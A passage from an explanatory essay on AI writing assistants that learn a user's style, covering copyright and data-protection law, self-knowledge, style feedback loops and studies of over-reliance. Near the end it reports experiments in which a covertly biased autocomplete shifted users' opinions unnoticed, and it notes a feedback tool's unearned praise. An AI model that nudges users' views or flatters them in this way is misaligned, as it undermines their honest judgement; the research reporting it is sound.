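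*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study of 727 people, found that readers thought it more necessary to disclose AI use than writers did. People also thought disclosure more necessary when the AI's text went directly into the finished piece, as it does in the skimmed reply. The gap between readers and writers fits with *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, in which many people did not credit the AI on their postcards.

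## Who owns the text and the style profile in law?

Ruth may want to know whether she owns her condolence letter. In law, that mostly means copyright, the right to stop other people from copying or publishing a text. When someone posts an ordinary letter, the recipient owns the paper but the writer keeps the copyright. Ruth could normally refuse to let a newspaper print her letter in ten years' time. But she can't refuse on copyright grounds if the letter has no author in law.

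A company usually stores the style profile, and data protection law gives Ruth more control over it than copyright does.

### What counts as authorship in the United States

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the fullest official account of the US position. The Office decides which works to register, and American owners need a registration to enforce their rights in court. Judges can disagree with its view of the law, but so far they have agreed that only a human can be an author. The human must also contribute expression, because nobody can own a bare idea or fact.

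The Office concludes that prompts alone don't make someone the author, at least with current technology, because the system makes too many of the expressive choices. As an example, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt was long, but it didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini supplied them, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

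In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt hundreds of times still leaves the result to chance, and hard work alone earns no copyright. The Office relies partly on disputes about commissioned work. In one, a man was the author of some maps because his printer followed his exact directions and did little more than transcribe. In another, a charity that gave a sculptor detailed suggestions had contributed only ideas. An executive who dictates a letter is like the man with the maps, and one who leaves the wording to a secretary is more like the charity. The executive's company would own the secretary's letter anyway, since employers own what their staff write for work, but that rule doesn't extend to AI systems because they can't be employees.

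Some respondents to the U.S. Copyright Office's consultation argued for "authorship by adoption", in which a user becomes the author by accepting an output. This is close to the philosophical argument that a letter is Ruth's if she stands behind it. It has some support in a 1951 ruling, in which the judges remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the slip as his own. But that engraver was already making the picture by hand. The Office rejects the view that adoption alone is enough for copyright. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that a gallery visitor who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one does not become its author.

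### Writing that survives, and writing that people add

People keep their rights in their own work that remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn picture of a mask with roses and got a realistic version. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves, but excluded the realistic lips and the lighting.

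By contrast, the Office refused to register *Suryast*, an image made by applying the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's own photograph. The photograph was no longer clearly visible in the result, and the applicant had too little control over how the software changed it.

A user can also gain copyright by editing or arranging what the system produces. In an early case, the Office accepted that a comic book's author owned its text and the arrangement of its pages, but not the individual AI images. Whether edits are creative enough depends on the case, although the standard is very low. The copyright covers only what the person added, and anyone registering a work must disclose more than trivial amounts of AI-generated material. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI generated works* (2025) treats these routes as good news for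 people who use AI. That seems fair for someone who edits heavily, but these routes offer little to someone who accepts drafts unchanged.

### Two court cases

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his machine had created on its own. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that US law requires a work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Court gave no reasons, and it can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

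Thaler's case settles little about writing assistants, because Thaler claimed no part in making the picture. *Allen v. Perlmutter* is more relevant, because Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to produce an image with Midjourney, an AI image generator. His main argument, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, is that Midjourney is a creative tool like a camera. The Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author, because a photographer arranges the subject, costume and pose.

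In January 2026, government lawyers replied in the U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026) that Allen had supplied ideas and chosen among the results, and that this isn't authorship however much effort it takes. The federal court in Colorado had not decided the case by July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) came out. A win for Allen would strengthen the claims of people who write long, detailed prompts, though one trial judge's decision wouldn't bind other courts.

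### Ruth's four letters under the US rules

No court appears to have ruled on a letter like any of Ruth's, so what follows applies the Office's principles to them.

Ruth owns the corrected draft. The tool fixed her spelling and untangled a sentence, and in the Office's view, this sort of help leaves the writer's copyright intact.

If Ruth accepts a suggested sentence in her letter, she owns the sentences she wrote and probably the letter as a whole, but not the suggestion by itself. To register its copyright, she might have to say which parts the machine wrote. That could be difficult in an editor that doesn't keep accepted suggestions marked.

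She owns much less of the drafted letter. Copyright doesn't cover the facts and ideas in her bullet points, and a phrase like "he taught my son to fish" is probably too short to protect. The three paragraphs the tool built from them would therefore belong to nobody, except where she rewrote them creatively. She would own more if she had typed a page of memories and the tool had kept her sentences. A longer prompt might make the letter feel more like hers, but it gives her copyright in the letter only if her wording survives.

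She owns none of the skimmed reply, although she is still answerable for it.

### Does it matter that the tool learned from Ruth?

Teaching the assistant her style probably doesn't make Ruth the author of the text it generates, although no court or copyright office seems to have decided the point. Ruth could argue that the Copyright Office objects to a machine filling the gaps in a prompt with its own choices, whereas her assistant fills them with her habits. One lawyer who responded to the Office's consultation suggested that people who guide a system through "curated training" might claim a form of joint authorship with it.

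The first problem with this argument is that copyright covers particular expression, and a style is a way of producing expression. US law excludes any "procedure, process, system" or "method of operation" from copyright. Ruth owns the email about the gate and the borrowed drill, but not the practice of following news with a dry aside that starts with "And", so a new sentence built that way doesn't copy anything she owns.

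The other problem is control. A profile makes the output more predictable, but the U.S. Copyright Office gives more weight to how much a person controls the result than to whether they could foresee it. Ruth's habits may influence what the tool writes to her friend, but the tool applies them. The Office also rejects joint authorship with a machine, because a machine can't intend to combine its work with hers.

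Her past writing helps her claim to own the new letter only if it reappears there. If the tool copies a whole sentence from an old condolence letter, she still owns that sentence. Oddly, a tool that copies heavily from her old emails, as Gemini 3 Pro did from people's reviews, would leave her owning more of the new letter than a better tool would by writing fresh sentences in her style.

### The same letters in other countries

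British law has a special rule for works "generated by computer" without a human author. The author in law is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation, and the copyright lasts for 50 years. The skimmed reply might therefore have an owner in Britain but not in the United States. It isn't clear whether that owner would be Ruth, who switched the tool on, or the company that built it. Parliament passed the rule in 1988, and the government found no case applying it to AI when it reviewed the law in 2022. In December 2024, the government opened another consultation that covered the rule.

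The Beijing Internet Court has given more weight than the Americans to the work people put into their prompts. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), it held that a man owned an image he had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, because it thought his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed personal expression. On that reasoning, Ruth might own a drafted letter if she had repeatedly told the tool what to change. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the decision. Under Japanese guidelines, the number of attempts and the content of the prompts are also relevant.

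European law looks closer to the American position. In 2024, a Czech court held that an AI tool can't be an author, and EU governments said that AI output can qualify for copyright only if the human input was significant.

### What control does Ruth have over the profile?

No law makes Ruth the outright owner of her profile. If she lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights over her personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data, and so were the examiner's comments on them. A description of how Ruth writes is much like an examiner's comments, so it is almost certainly personal data too.

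Trained weights are less obviously personal data, because nobody can read Ruth's habits in them. But in a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, gave the example of a model trained on someone's voice recordings to mimic that person, and did not consider it anonymous. The same reasoning should apply to an adapter trained to imitate one person's emails.

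The table shows how four GDPR rights would probably apply to a style profile. This is an interpretation, since there seems to be no ruling on one.

| Right | Stored samples | Written description | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the texts | A copy of the description | An explanation would be more useful than a copy |
| Correction | Little to correct, since they record what she wrote | Yes, if it is inaccurate | Difficult without retraining |
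| Deletion | Usually, if she withdraws her consent | The same | The same, by deleting her adapter |
| Transfer to another service | Yes, if she supplied them | Probably not | Probably not |

The right to correction has limits. In *Nowak*, the court pointed out that a candidate couldn't use it to change wrong answers after the exam. Likewise, Ruth couldn't use it to make her profile describe the prose she wishes she had written. She could object if the profile recorded that she never uses "I" when her emails use it often. The profile by Patel and colleagues contained a similar mistake.

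The right to transfer data covers data that a person has provided, but EU regulators' guidelines exclude what a company infers from it. Ruth could take her ten years of email to a competitor, which could build a new profile, but the first company probably wouldn't have to hand over the profile it made. Her archive also contains other people's data, including her friend's emails, and she can't transfer it in a way that harms their rights.

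The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. California lets residents see, correct and delete personal information that larger companies hold about them, and counts a profile inferred from other data as personal information. Users elsewhere may have trouble finding out what a company has taken. A federal judge in California dismissed a class action over Google's alleged use of Gemini to track private emails and chats, partly because the users hadn't specified what data Google accessed. The users may amend their claim, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. Access requests under European law are partly meant to give people such details.

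### What the companies' terms cover

Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, users kept the rights to what they typed and received any rights OpenAI had in the output. This transfer wouldn't make Ruth the legal author of the skimmed reply, because OpenAI can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. The terms also divided a user's content into input and output, and a profile that a tool derives from her writing doesn't clearly belong to either.

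Companies differ on whether they train models on users' text. OpenAI's terms allowed it to use consumers' content to improve its models unless the consumer opted out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers to choose whether their chats could train its models. Google stated in November 2025 that it doesn't use the contents of Gmail to train Gemini. Terms are usually stricter for business accounts, and companies often revise their terms.

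These policies mostly cover the general models that all users share. A company could honour a promise never to train its general model on Ruth's emails and still use those emails to build a profile for drafting her letters. Ruth would need to check separately whether the company keeps such a profile, who can use it, and what happens to it when she closes her account.

### When an employer keeps the profile

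Suppose Ruth works for a charity, and its AI writing assistant has learned her style from the appeals she writes to donors. If she leaves and the charity keeps using her style profile, copyright law gives her almost no grounds to object. The charity probably owns the copyright in her old appeals because she wrote them as part of her job, and nobody owns the style.

Data protection law gives Ruth more control over the profile. In the EU, the charity would need a lawful reason to keep it and could do so only for as long as its purpose required. If the purpose was to help Ruth write, it ended when she left. If the charity claimed a legitimate interest in keeping its appeals consistent, she could object, and the charity would have to show compelling reasons to continue. Her earlier consent may not be valid, since regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. She would normally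 have to raise this with the charity, because the software company only processes the data on its behalf.

In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined a company that had kept a former managing director's email addresses active long after he left. Keeping a profile that can write new emails in a former employee's style seems harder to justify than keeping an old address active, particularly if the employer signs the emails with her name.

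### When somebody else imitates the style

Ruth can't stop others from writing in her style, under the same rule that keeps her from owning letters written in it. The same is true of famous novelists, even though fine-tuned models can now imitate them better than trained writers can. To win a copyright claim over the output, an author has to show that it is substantially similar to a particular work. An artist recently failed to show this for images, and a New York judge dismissed his claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

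Authors may do better by objecting to the copying of their books to train models. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a federal judge in California suggested that such copying could be unlawful if it let a model flood the market with competing books. The plaintiffs lost because they hadn't produced evidence of this. Such a claim would protect the market for authors' books, but it wouldn't give them rights in a style.

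The law protects names much more strongly than styles, which is why a dispute over the writing assistant Grammarly centers on the use of names. Its Expert Review feature gave paying users AI feedback presented as coming from, or inspired by, well-known people. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* mentions Stephen King and Steven Pinker among them, and none of those listed appears to have given permission. The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, and Superhuman withdrew the feature the same day. According to the Authors Guild, the advice attributed to Angwin included adding an anecdote about a fictional person, which could end a journalist's career.

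Angwin accuses Superhuman of selling "an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise", in a statement quoted by Legal Reader. But her suit relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. New York's law covers a person's name, picture, likeness and voice, and California's also covers a signature, but neither mentions writing style. If Superhuman had given the same advice without naming anyone, Angwin would have a much weaker case.

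A writer might try to extend the precedent of *Midler v. Ford* (1988). In that case, a US appeals court held that an advertiser couldn't deliberately use another singer to imitate Bette Midler's distinctive voice to sell cars, even with permission to use the song. A lawyer could argue that a famous novelist's prose identifies her as clearly as Midler's voice identifies Midler. No court seems to have accepted this, and it would be a big step, because writers have always learned by imitating one another. In a 2024 report, the Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and appearance, but did not recommend extending it to artistic style.

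The argument from *Midler* would not help Ruth, because only her friends and family would recognise her prose. If a stranger trained a model on her emails and used it to write to her friend as "R.", she could complain about the impersonation, the use of her personal data and perhaps the copying of the emails, but she would have no claim over the short sentences or the "And".

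## Does a style profile help writers understand themselves?

A written style profile could teach Ruth something about herself. She may not know that she starts sentences with "And", or that most of her emails end with a joke, until she reads it there. Writers already have other ways to notice their habits. Some writers in *Making the Write Connections* (2025) read their drafts aloud to "discover repetition" or mark up a printed copy. But reading aloud covers only one text at a time, while a profile can draw on ten years of her writing.

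Critics think the same tool can prevent a more important kind of discovery. Suppose Ruth gets stuck after "I keep thinking about" and doesn't ask for help. After a minute, she realises she's bothered that she never thanked her friend's husband for teaching her son to fish. If the tool had finished the sentence with "the summers at the lake", she would probably have accepted it. That would have been true enough, but she wouldn't have found out what was bothering her.

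Both sides could be right, because they mean different kinds of self-knowledge. A profile describes how Ruth writes, but she often finds out what she thinks by deciding what to write.

A lot also depends on what the tool does with the profile. Patel and colleagues extracted one from a music critic's reviews, and it quoted the phrase "nosing their way". Another review by the same critic, which the model wasn't given, contains "nosed its way towards disco's rhythms". A critic who read this profile might decide not to use the metaphor again, but a tool that wrote the next review from it could easily repeat the metaphor.

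### What professional writers wanted

Hwang and colleagues asked 19 professional writers what makes writing authentic, then had them write with two versions of an AI assistant. Both versions ran on GPT-4 and suggested sentences when the writer pressed a key. One also had a 200-word sample of the writer's work in its prompt. Each writer produced about 200 words with each version, in random order, and learned only afterwards how the two differed.

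Sixteen of the writers connected authenticity with expressing their own identity or experience. About half as many mentioned whether a text sounds like its author, which is the part of authenticity a style profile can help with. Several cared about what happens to the writer while writing. One said that authenticity involves "constantly reshaping your worldview through and in your writing". An old writing sample can't provide that reshaping, since it shows only how the person wrote at the time.

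Most of the writers preferred the personalised version, although the researchers asked them after revealing which version was which. The writers said it needed less correction and left them free to think about content. They also worried that they would accept more from a tool that sounded like them. Many believed they had contributed more to the text with the ordinary version, because they had to fix more of it.

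The session logs don't support this worry for the group as a whole. Writers asked for suggestions about equally often with both versions, and their average acceptance rates differed by only about 2 percentage points. But with so few people, the true difference could be as large as about 15 points in either direction. So the experiment doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found in a much larger group that a style profile increased the AI's share of the text.

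As the critics would expect, two of the writers accepted a much larger share of the personalised suggestions than of the ordinary ones (67% against 41% for one, 71% against 20% for the other). Since the averages were nearly equal, the other 17 must on average have accepted a slightly smaller share of the personalised suggestions. Perhaps a profile makes a few people much less selective and others slightly more selective. The differences could also be due to chance, since a 200-word passage leaves room for only a handful of suggestions.

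Thirty keen readers then judged work by six of the writers. Each reader saw one writer's original sample and the two passages that writer had produced with AI. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant that a person had definitely written the passage alone, the samples averaged 3.7, the personalised passages 3.0 and the ordinary ones 3.1. So readers could tell the unaided work apart to some extent, although the paper's abstract states that they couldn't. The writers had chosen those samples to represent themselves and written them without a time limit, which may explain part of the gap.

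The researchers next told the readers which passage the author had written unaided and asked how well the other two preserved the author's voice. The personalised passages averaged 3.3 and the ordinary ones 3.4. The writers felt that personalisation helped preserve their voice, but their readers saw no difference. A longer sample, or a newer model than those available when the data were collected in 2023, might have produced a difference.

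Many of the writers wanted help before and after writing, such as gathering material or getting comments on a draft, and didn't particularly want more text in their own style. Some wanted an assistant to analyse their work and predict how readers might react, so they could learn from it and make the changes themselves. The more experienced writers were especially concerned that beginners might adopt a tool's suggestions before developing a style. Hwang and colleagues conclude that designers should personalise feedback and reading recommendations, rather than suggested sentences, to help writers grow.

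### Reading a description of your own style

GhostWriter, the experimental editor with an editable style description, offers some of this feedback. Yeh and colleagues watched 18 employees of a large technology company use it. The participants first rewrote a draft to match the style of an imaginary client's travel blog, then wrote a short story in the style of a sample they had brought, which could be their own work or someone else's.

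Participants opened the style description about five times per task, often right after the tool updated it, and edited it about twice. One was "impressed how the system understood and incorporated my style". Another found it helpful to get feedback on style while writing.

Participants were less interested in how the description had changed. GhostWriter's history page compares successive versions, and they opened it only about once per task. One said of the tool's extra pages, "I didn't have the patience to go through all of it". But each task took less than an hour, so there wasn't much history to see. A record of how Ruth's style had changed over ten years might interest her more.

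Some participants also struggled to put a style into words and asked for drop-down menus or a more structured format instead. Five wanted a way to check whether the description was accurate. Yeh and colleagues had relied on their own inspection and on ratings from GPT-4, which generally gave the descriptions, written by another language model, at least 8 out of 10.

The study shows that people will read a style description and use it to steer a tool. It provides little evidence about self-understanding, because somebody who edits a description of a travel blog mostly learns about the blog. The researchers also didn't test whether participants knew more about their own writing afterwards. They could do so by showing people their own profile beside a stranger's and asking which is theirs. But people might well choose a description because it flatters them, as some people do when they pick the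 photograph that looks most like them.

### Tools that comment and tools that write

A tool can also show writers their habits without drafting anything for them. *IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that records every keystroke and uses the pattern to guess what the writer is doing. It treats a long pause before a burst of text as planning, steady typing as drafting, and a run of deletions as revising. It shades the passages the writer has changed most. The writer can also ask questions, such as where she got stuck, and a language model answers with quotations from earlier versions of her text.

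Fourteen creative writers tried a prototype in a single session, and 11 used the finished version over one to three weeks. Several noticed things about their writing that they had missed. One hadn't been aware of pausing. Another knew they liked em dashes but not how close together they used them, and said that learning this helped them avoid the problem later. A third asked about tone and learned that an essay had moved from slangy and diary-like to reflective, then kept this in mind when choosing words.

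One participant, whose writing teachers had advised against editing while drafting, used the tool to answer that criticism. A graph of the keystrokes showed constant small changes, which the participant interpreted as "testing out words" to find the next sentence. The graph doesn't show whether this description is better than the teachers', but it gave the writer something specific to think about.

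Not everyone liked it. One writer had heard the same comments from human editors and found them frustrating. Another felt that the prototype was trying "to put me in a box". Two became self-conscious, and one of them wrote more slowly.

The comments could also be too generous. IRIS described one participant as solving two problems at once in a scene, when the writer had only been trying to get a character to a birthday party. The writer found the comment encouraging and wondered whether it revealed unsuspected skill. Such praise may help a writer's confidence, but it doesn't clearly improve self-knowledge. Zhou and colleagues relied on interviews and had no comparison group, so they can't show that IRIS made anyone's view of their own writing more accurate.

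Still, IRIS records the stages a text goes through as it is written, which an ordinary style profile, built from finished texts, does not include. In the longer study, IRIS recorded an average of 879 stages for each text, and the final texts averaged 1,952 words. If Ruth typed a joke, remembered that her friend was grieving and deleted it, IRIS would have a record of the deletion, while her style profile would contain only the jokes she had kept.

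One product can do both jobs. The assistant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) acknowledges what the writer has just done and then asks a question about it. A "Help Me Write" button beside the question inserts or revises text directly. If the assistant asked Ruth why the summers at the lake mattered, she could work out the answer herself or press the button and get a sentence without doing so.

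The difference matters especially in private journals, which many people keep to understand themselves. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of AI tools for tracking emotions, covers both kinds of tool. AutoJournaling produces entries from continuous screenshots of the user's phone, while others lead people through exercises about their strengths or their future. An entry made from screenshots could remind Ruth what she did on Tuesday, but she wouldn't have had to decide what mattered about it.

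There is little evidence yet on what personalised journals do for people over time. *Persode* (2025), which describes a journaling assistant that adapts to its user, leaves extensive user testing and long-term studies for later. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked ordinary or personalised models for advice daily for five days. The paper notes that researchers have hardly examined how personalised models affect people's view of themselves.

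### Can a profile hold a writer to her past?

A tool can build a profile only from existing texts. If Ruth's taste changes, her assistant will still base its suggestions on her old emails. When she accepts those suggestions, they become part of her sent mail, and the assistant may use them to update her profile. Critics fear that each round makes her writing less varied and more like the profile.

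The following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose Ruth puts a dry aside in 60 of every 100 emails when she writes alone. The tool exaggerates the habit, because its description of her style mentions the asides but not how often she leaves them out. If p is the share of emails in her profile that contain an aside, the share in the tool's drafts is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

When p is 0.6, this is 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69. After every batch of 100 emails, the tool discards the old profile and builds a new one from that batch. The table shows how many emails in each batch contain an aside.

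| Batch | Ruth sends every draft unchanged | Ruth writes half of her emails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60 | 60 |
| First | 69 | 65 |
| Second | 84 | 68 |
| Third | 96 | 71 |
| Fourth | Nearly 100 | 73 |

If Ruth sends every draft, her emails without a joking aside have almost disappeared by the fourth batch. If she writes half of her emails herself, the number with an aside levels off at 75, because her own emails keep adding variety to the profile. If the tool used asides exactly as often as she does, the number would stay at 60 however many drafts she sent. So the loop reduces variety only if the tool exaggerates her habits, or if she accepts typical drafts more readily than unusual ones.

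Even exact copying causes problems if Ruth's style changes. Suppose she now wants an aside in only 20 of every 100 emails, but the tool drafts half of her emails from her old profile. Out of 100 emails, the 50 she writes will contain 10 asides and the tool's 50 will contain 30. That makes 40, twice as many as she wants.

Real tools could plausibly exaggerate a writer's habits, because people don't follow their own habits consistently. Patel and colleagues found that the music critic left out a fractional star rating that the profile listed as a trademark. A Reddit user whose profile predicted numbered lists gave suggestions in ordinary sentences. A tool that followed these profiles strictly would have repeated the habits more consistently than the writers did.

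Nobody appears to have measured this loop in real people's writing over time. Thejaswi and colleagues modelled a similar loop mathematically, but they treated each writer's preferred style as fixed and tested the model only on simulated writers. They recommend long-term studies of real people using fixed, updating and personalised assistants.

The closest measurement is of how people phrase requests to a chatbot. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chat sessions by 7,955 users in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*. Most people settled into a limited set of phrases within a few sessions, and phrases they used early on were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again.

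The study shows that people can become repetitive even without a style profile, although it looked at requests to a chatbot, which are not much like letters. If Ruth's emails grew more alike after she started using her assistant, we would have to compare her with people who used an ordinary one before attributing the change to her assistant.

Researchers can track how a person's style changes over time. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) compared texts by 2,100 authors from before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some authors adapted their style moderately, while others kept writing in ways that were hard for language models to predict. This comparison can't isolate the effect of personalised tools, but researchers could repeat it with people known to use them.

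### Ways out of the loop

Ruth can edit her profile, which is the obvious reply to the critics, but GhostWriter's users mostly edited theirs early on. They asked the tool to update its description about four times as often in the first half of a task as in the second, and opened the description about twice as often. If people set up a profile and then forget it, being able to edit it won't help much with a style that changes over ten years. However, an hour's work is limited evidence for what people would do over ten years, and a tool could remind its users to check.

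Ruth could also keep several profiles. Eight of GhostWriter's 18 users wanted to store more than one style or choose from templates. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which creates simulated users for testing AI systems, gives each user one voice and adapts it to each platform, varying the length, the emoji and how much the person reveals. Separate profiles would stop Ruth's emails to her boss from influencing her letters to friends. But each profile would still be based on old texts, and on fewer of them, so her profile for condolence letters might be based on only three.

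A more direct solution is to update the profile only from texts that Ruth writes without help. In the illustration, the tool would still exaggerate her asides, but the exaggeration wouldn't build up from one batch to the next. This works only if she keeps writing some emails alone, because her profile would never change if the tool drafted everything.

Finally, seeing a habit clearly can be a reason to drop it. The IRIS user with the em dashes did this, but that person was still writing their own sentences. If Ruth reads that she ends most of her letters with a joke and decides not to do so in condolence letters, a tool that drafts them will keep adding jokes until she changes the profile. The profiles by Patel and colleagues have a place for habits to avoid, so she could put the exception there. She might never have thought of it without seeing the habit written down.

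## Does reliance on the tool change how people write and think?

Most of these remedies work only if Ruth keeps writing some emails herself and reads the tool's drafts properly. Critics expect her to do less of both as the tool gets better at imitating her, and they call the result over-reliance. The term is more useful if it means accepting help in a way the writer would reject on reflection, or in a way that weakens an ability she wants to keep. People often use it more loosely, for any heavy use of a tool they dislike.

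By this definition, heavy use can be harmless. Suppose Ruth's assistant answers her dentist's emails for ten years, and she is glad not to do it herself. She hasn't relied on it too much, even if she has become worse at writing such emails. But she could over-rely on it in a single use, if she skims its reply to a bereaved friend, sends it, and wishes the next day that she had written it herself. So researchers can't detect over-reliance just by counting how often people use an assistant or how much of its text they keep. They have to find out what people would accept after thinking about it, or take the tool away and see what they can still do.

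### Your Brain on ChatGPT

The best-known study to take the tool away from its users is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). It divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Most were students at Boston-area universities, and they had 20 minutes for each essay (The Decoder, *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*). Each participant kept the same method for three sessions, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). In a fourth session, 18 of them switched. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

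In the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also struggled to quote what they had just written. When former ChatGPT users wrote without the tool in the fourth session, their connectivity was still weaker in two frequency bands. The researchers call the downside of relying on the tool "cognitive debt".

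The results from the first three sessions don't show that anyone lost an ability, since people naturally find it harder to quote a sentence they didn't compose. Only the fourth session tested what people could do once the tool was gone, and it had 18 participants split between two groups.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a commentary on the study, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also point out that participants had seen the fourth session's topics before. No group wrote about a familiar topic with its old tool, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. The study's paper also contradicts itself about that session. One passage reports that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, and another reports the reverse.

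Stanković and colleagues question the idea of a debt too. Weaker connectivity might reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. The search-engine group had also handed over part of the work, yet they could quote their essays about as well as the group with no tools.

Kosmyna's team calls the study preliminary on its website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. One limitation the team mentions is that the study didn't separate stages such as generating ideas and writing, so we can't tell whether the differences came from using ChatGPT to generate ideas or to word them. The distinction matters here because style profiles mostly affect wording.

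### Larger tests without the tool

Most of the better experiments don't involve writing. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the remaining problems, people who had used it did worse and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout.

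*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) mentions that the same research found a similar pattern for reading. It also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with access to GPT-4 performed 48% better in maths practice, but scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it.

These experiments are good evidence that getting answers too easily can interfere with learning. They are weaker evidence about Ruth, who learned to write letters decades ago. An ability she already has might fade slowly or hardly at all. The loss of persistence seems more relevant to her. If she can always get a sentence from the tool when she is stuck, she may start asking for one after five seconds instead of a minute, and in the rest of that minute she might have remembered that she never thanked her friend's husband.

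The evidence from writing is thinner. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) tested students immediately after removing their AI support. Those who had done well with the AI tended to do well without it, but this may just mean that they were already good writers. Students who knew more about generative AI did slightly better, and the design of the assistant made no detectable difference. *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction* reviews other classroom studies and describes mixed results. Some students produced better final drafts with AI, while others overestimated their own ability or struggled to perform as well without it.

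Nobody appears to have tested how a style-matched assistant affects people's ability to write without it. There is some reason to expect a worse effect than an ordinary assistant has. When an ordinary assistant offers a sentence in its default style, a writer has to rewrite it to sound like herself, which gives her some practice. A good style profile makes that rewriting unnecessary. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving people a personalised assistant, an ordinary one or none for several months, and comparing letters they wrote alone before and after. They should also ask which abilities people wanted to keep.

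### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Reliance might change people's opinions as well as their skills. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

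Using the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a participant's sentence would match the assistant's slant. It also seemed to change participants' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant was favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

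Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its text. The assistant had more influence on the posts of people who finished quickly, but it still clearly affected the posts of people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

Most people didn't notice that the assistant was biased. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced or unreasonable. Experts may also miss an AI's influence. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants in one experiment followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude, but few acknowledged that it had influenced their decision.

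The 2023 experiment used an early model, a single topic and a deliberately extreme bias, so it showed what an assistant could do rather than what assistants normally did. Some of the same researchers have since tested other subjects and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that biased suggestions moved people's attitudes towards the AI's position even if people used none of its words.

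That last finding suggests that being able to reject a suggestion isn't enough to keep Ruth safe, because she has to read it first. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, one participant complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another typed faster to keep the assistant's ideas from interrupting.

### Do warnings help?

The Cornell researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" and that attitudes still shifted.

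Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found much the same with a chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss conflicts in their own lives with an AI that tended to take their side. A label saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less. But it didn't reliably make them less convinced they were right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

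Röttger's warnings about distorted paragraphs also failed. All these warnings were general, so pointing out the specific sentence that causes the problem might still work better.

### How much influence builds up?

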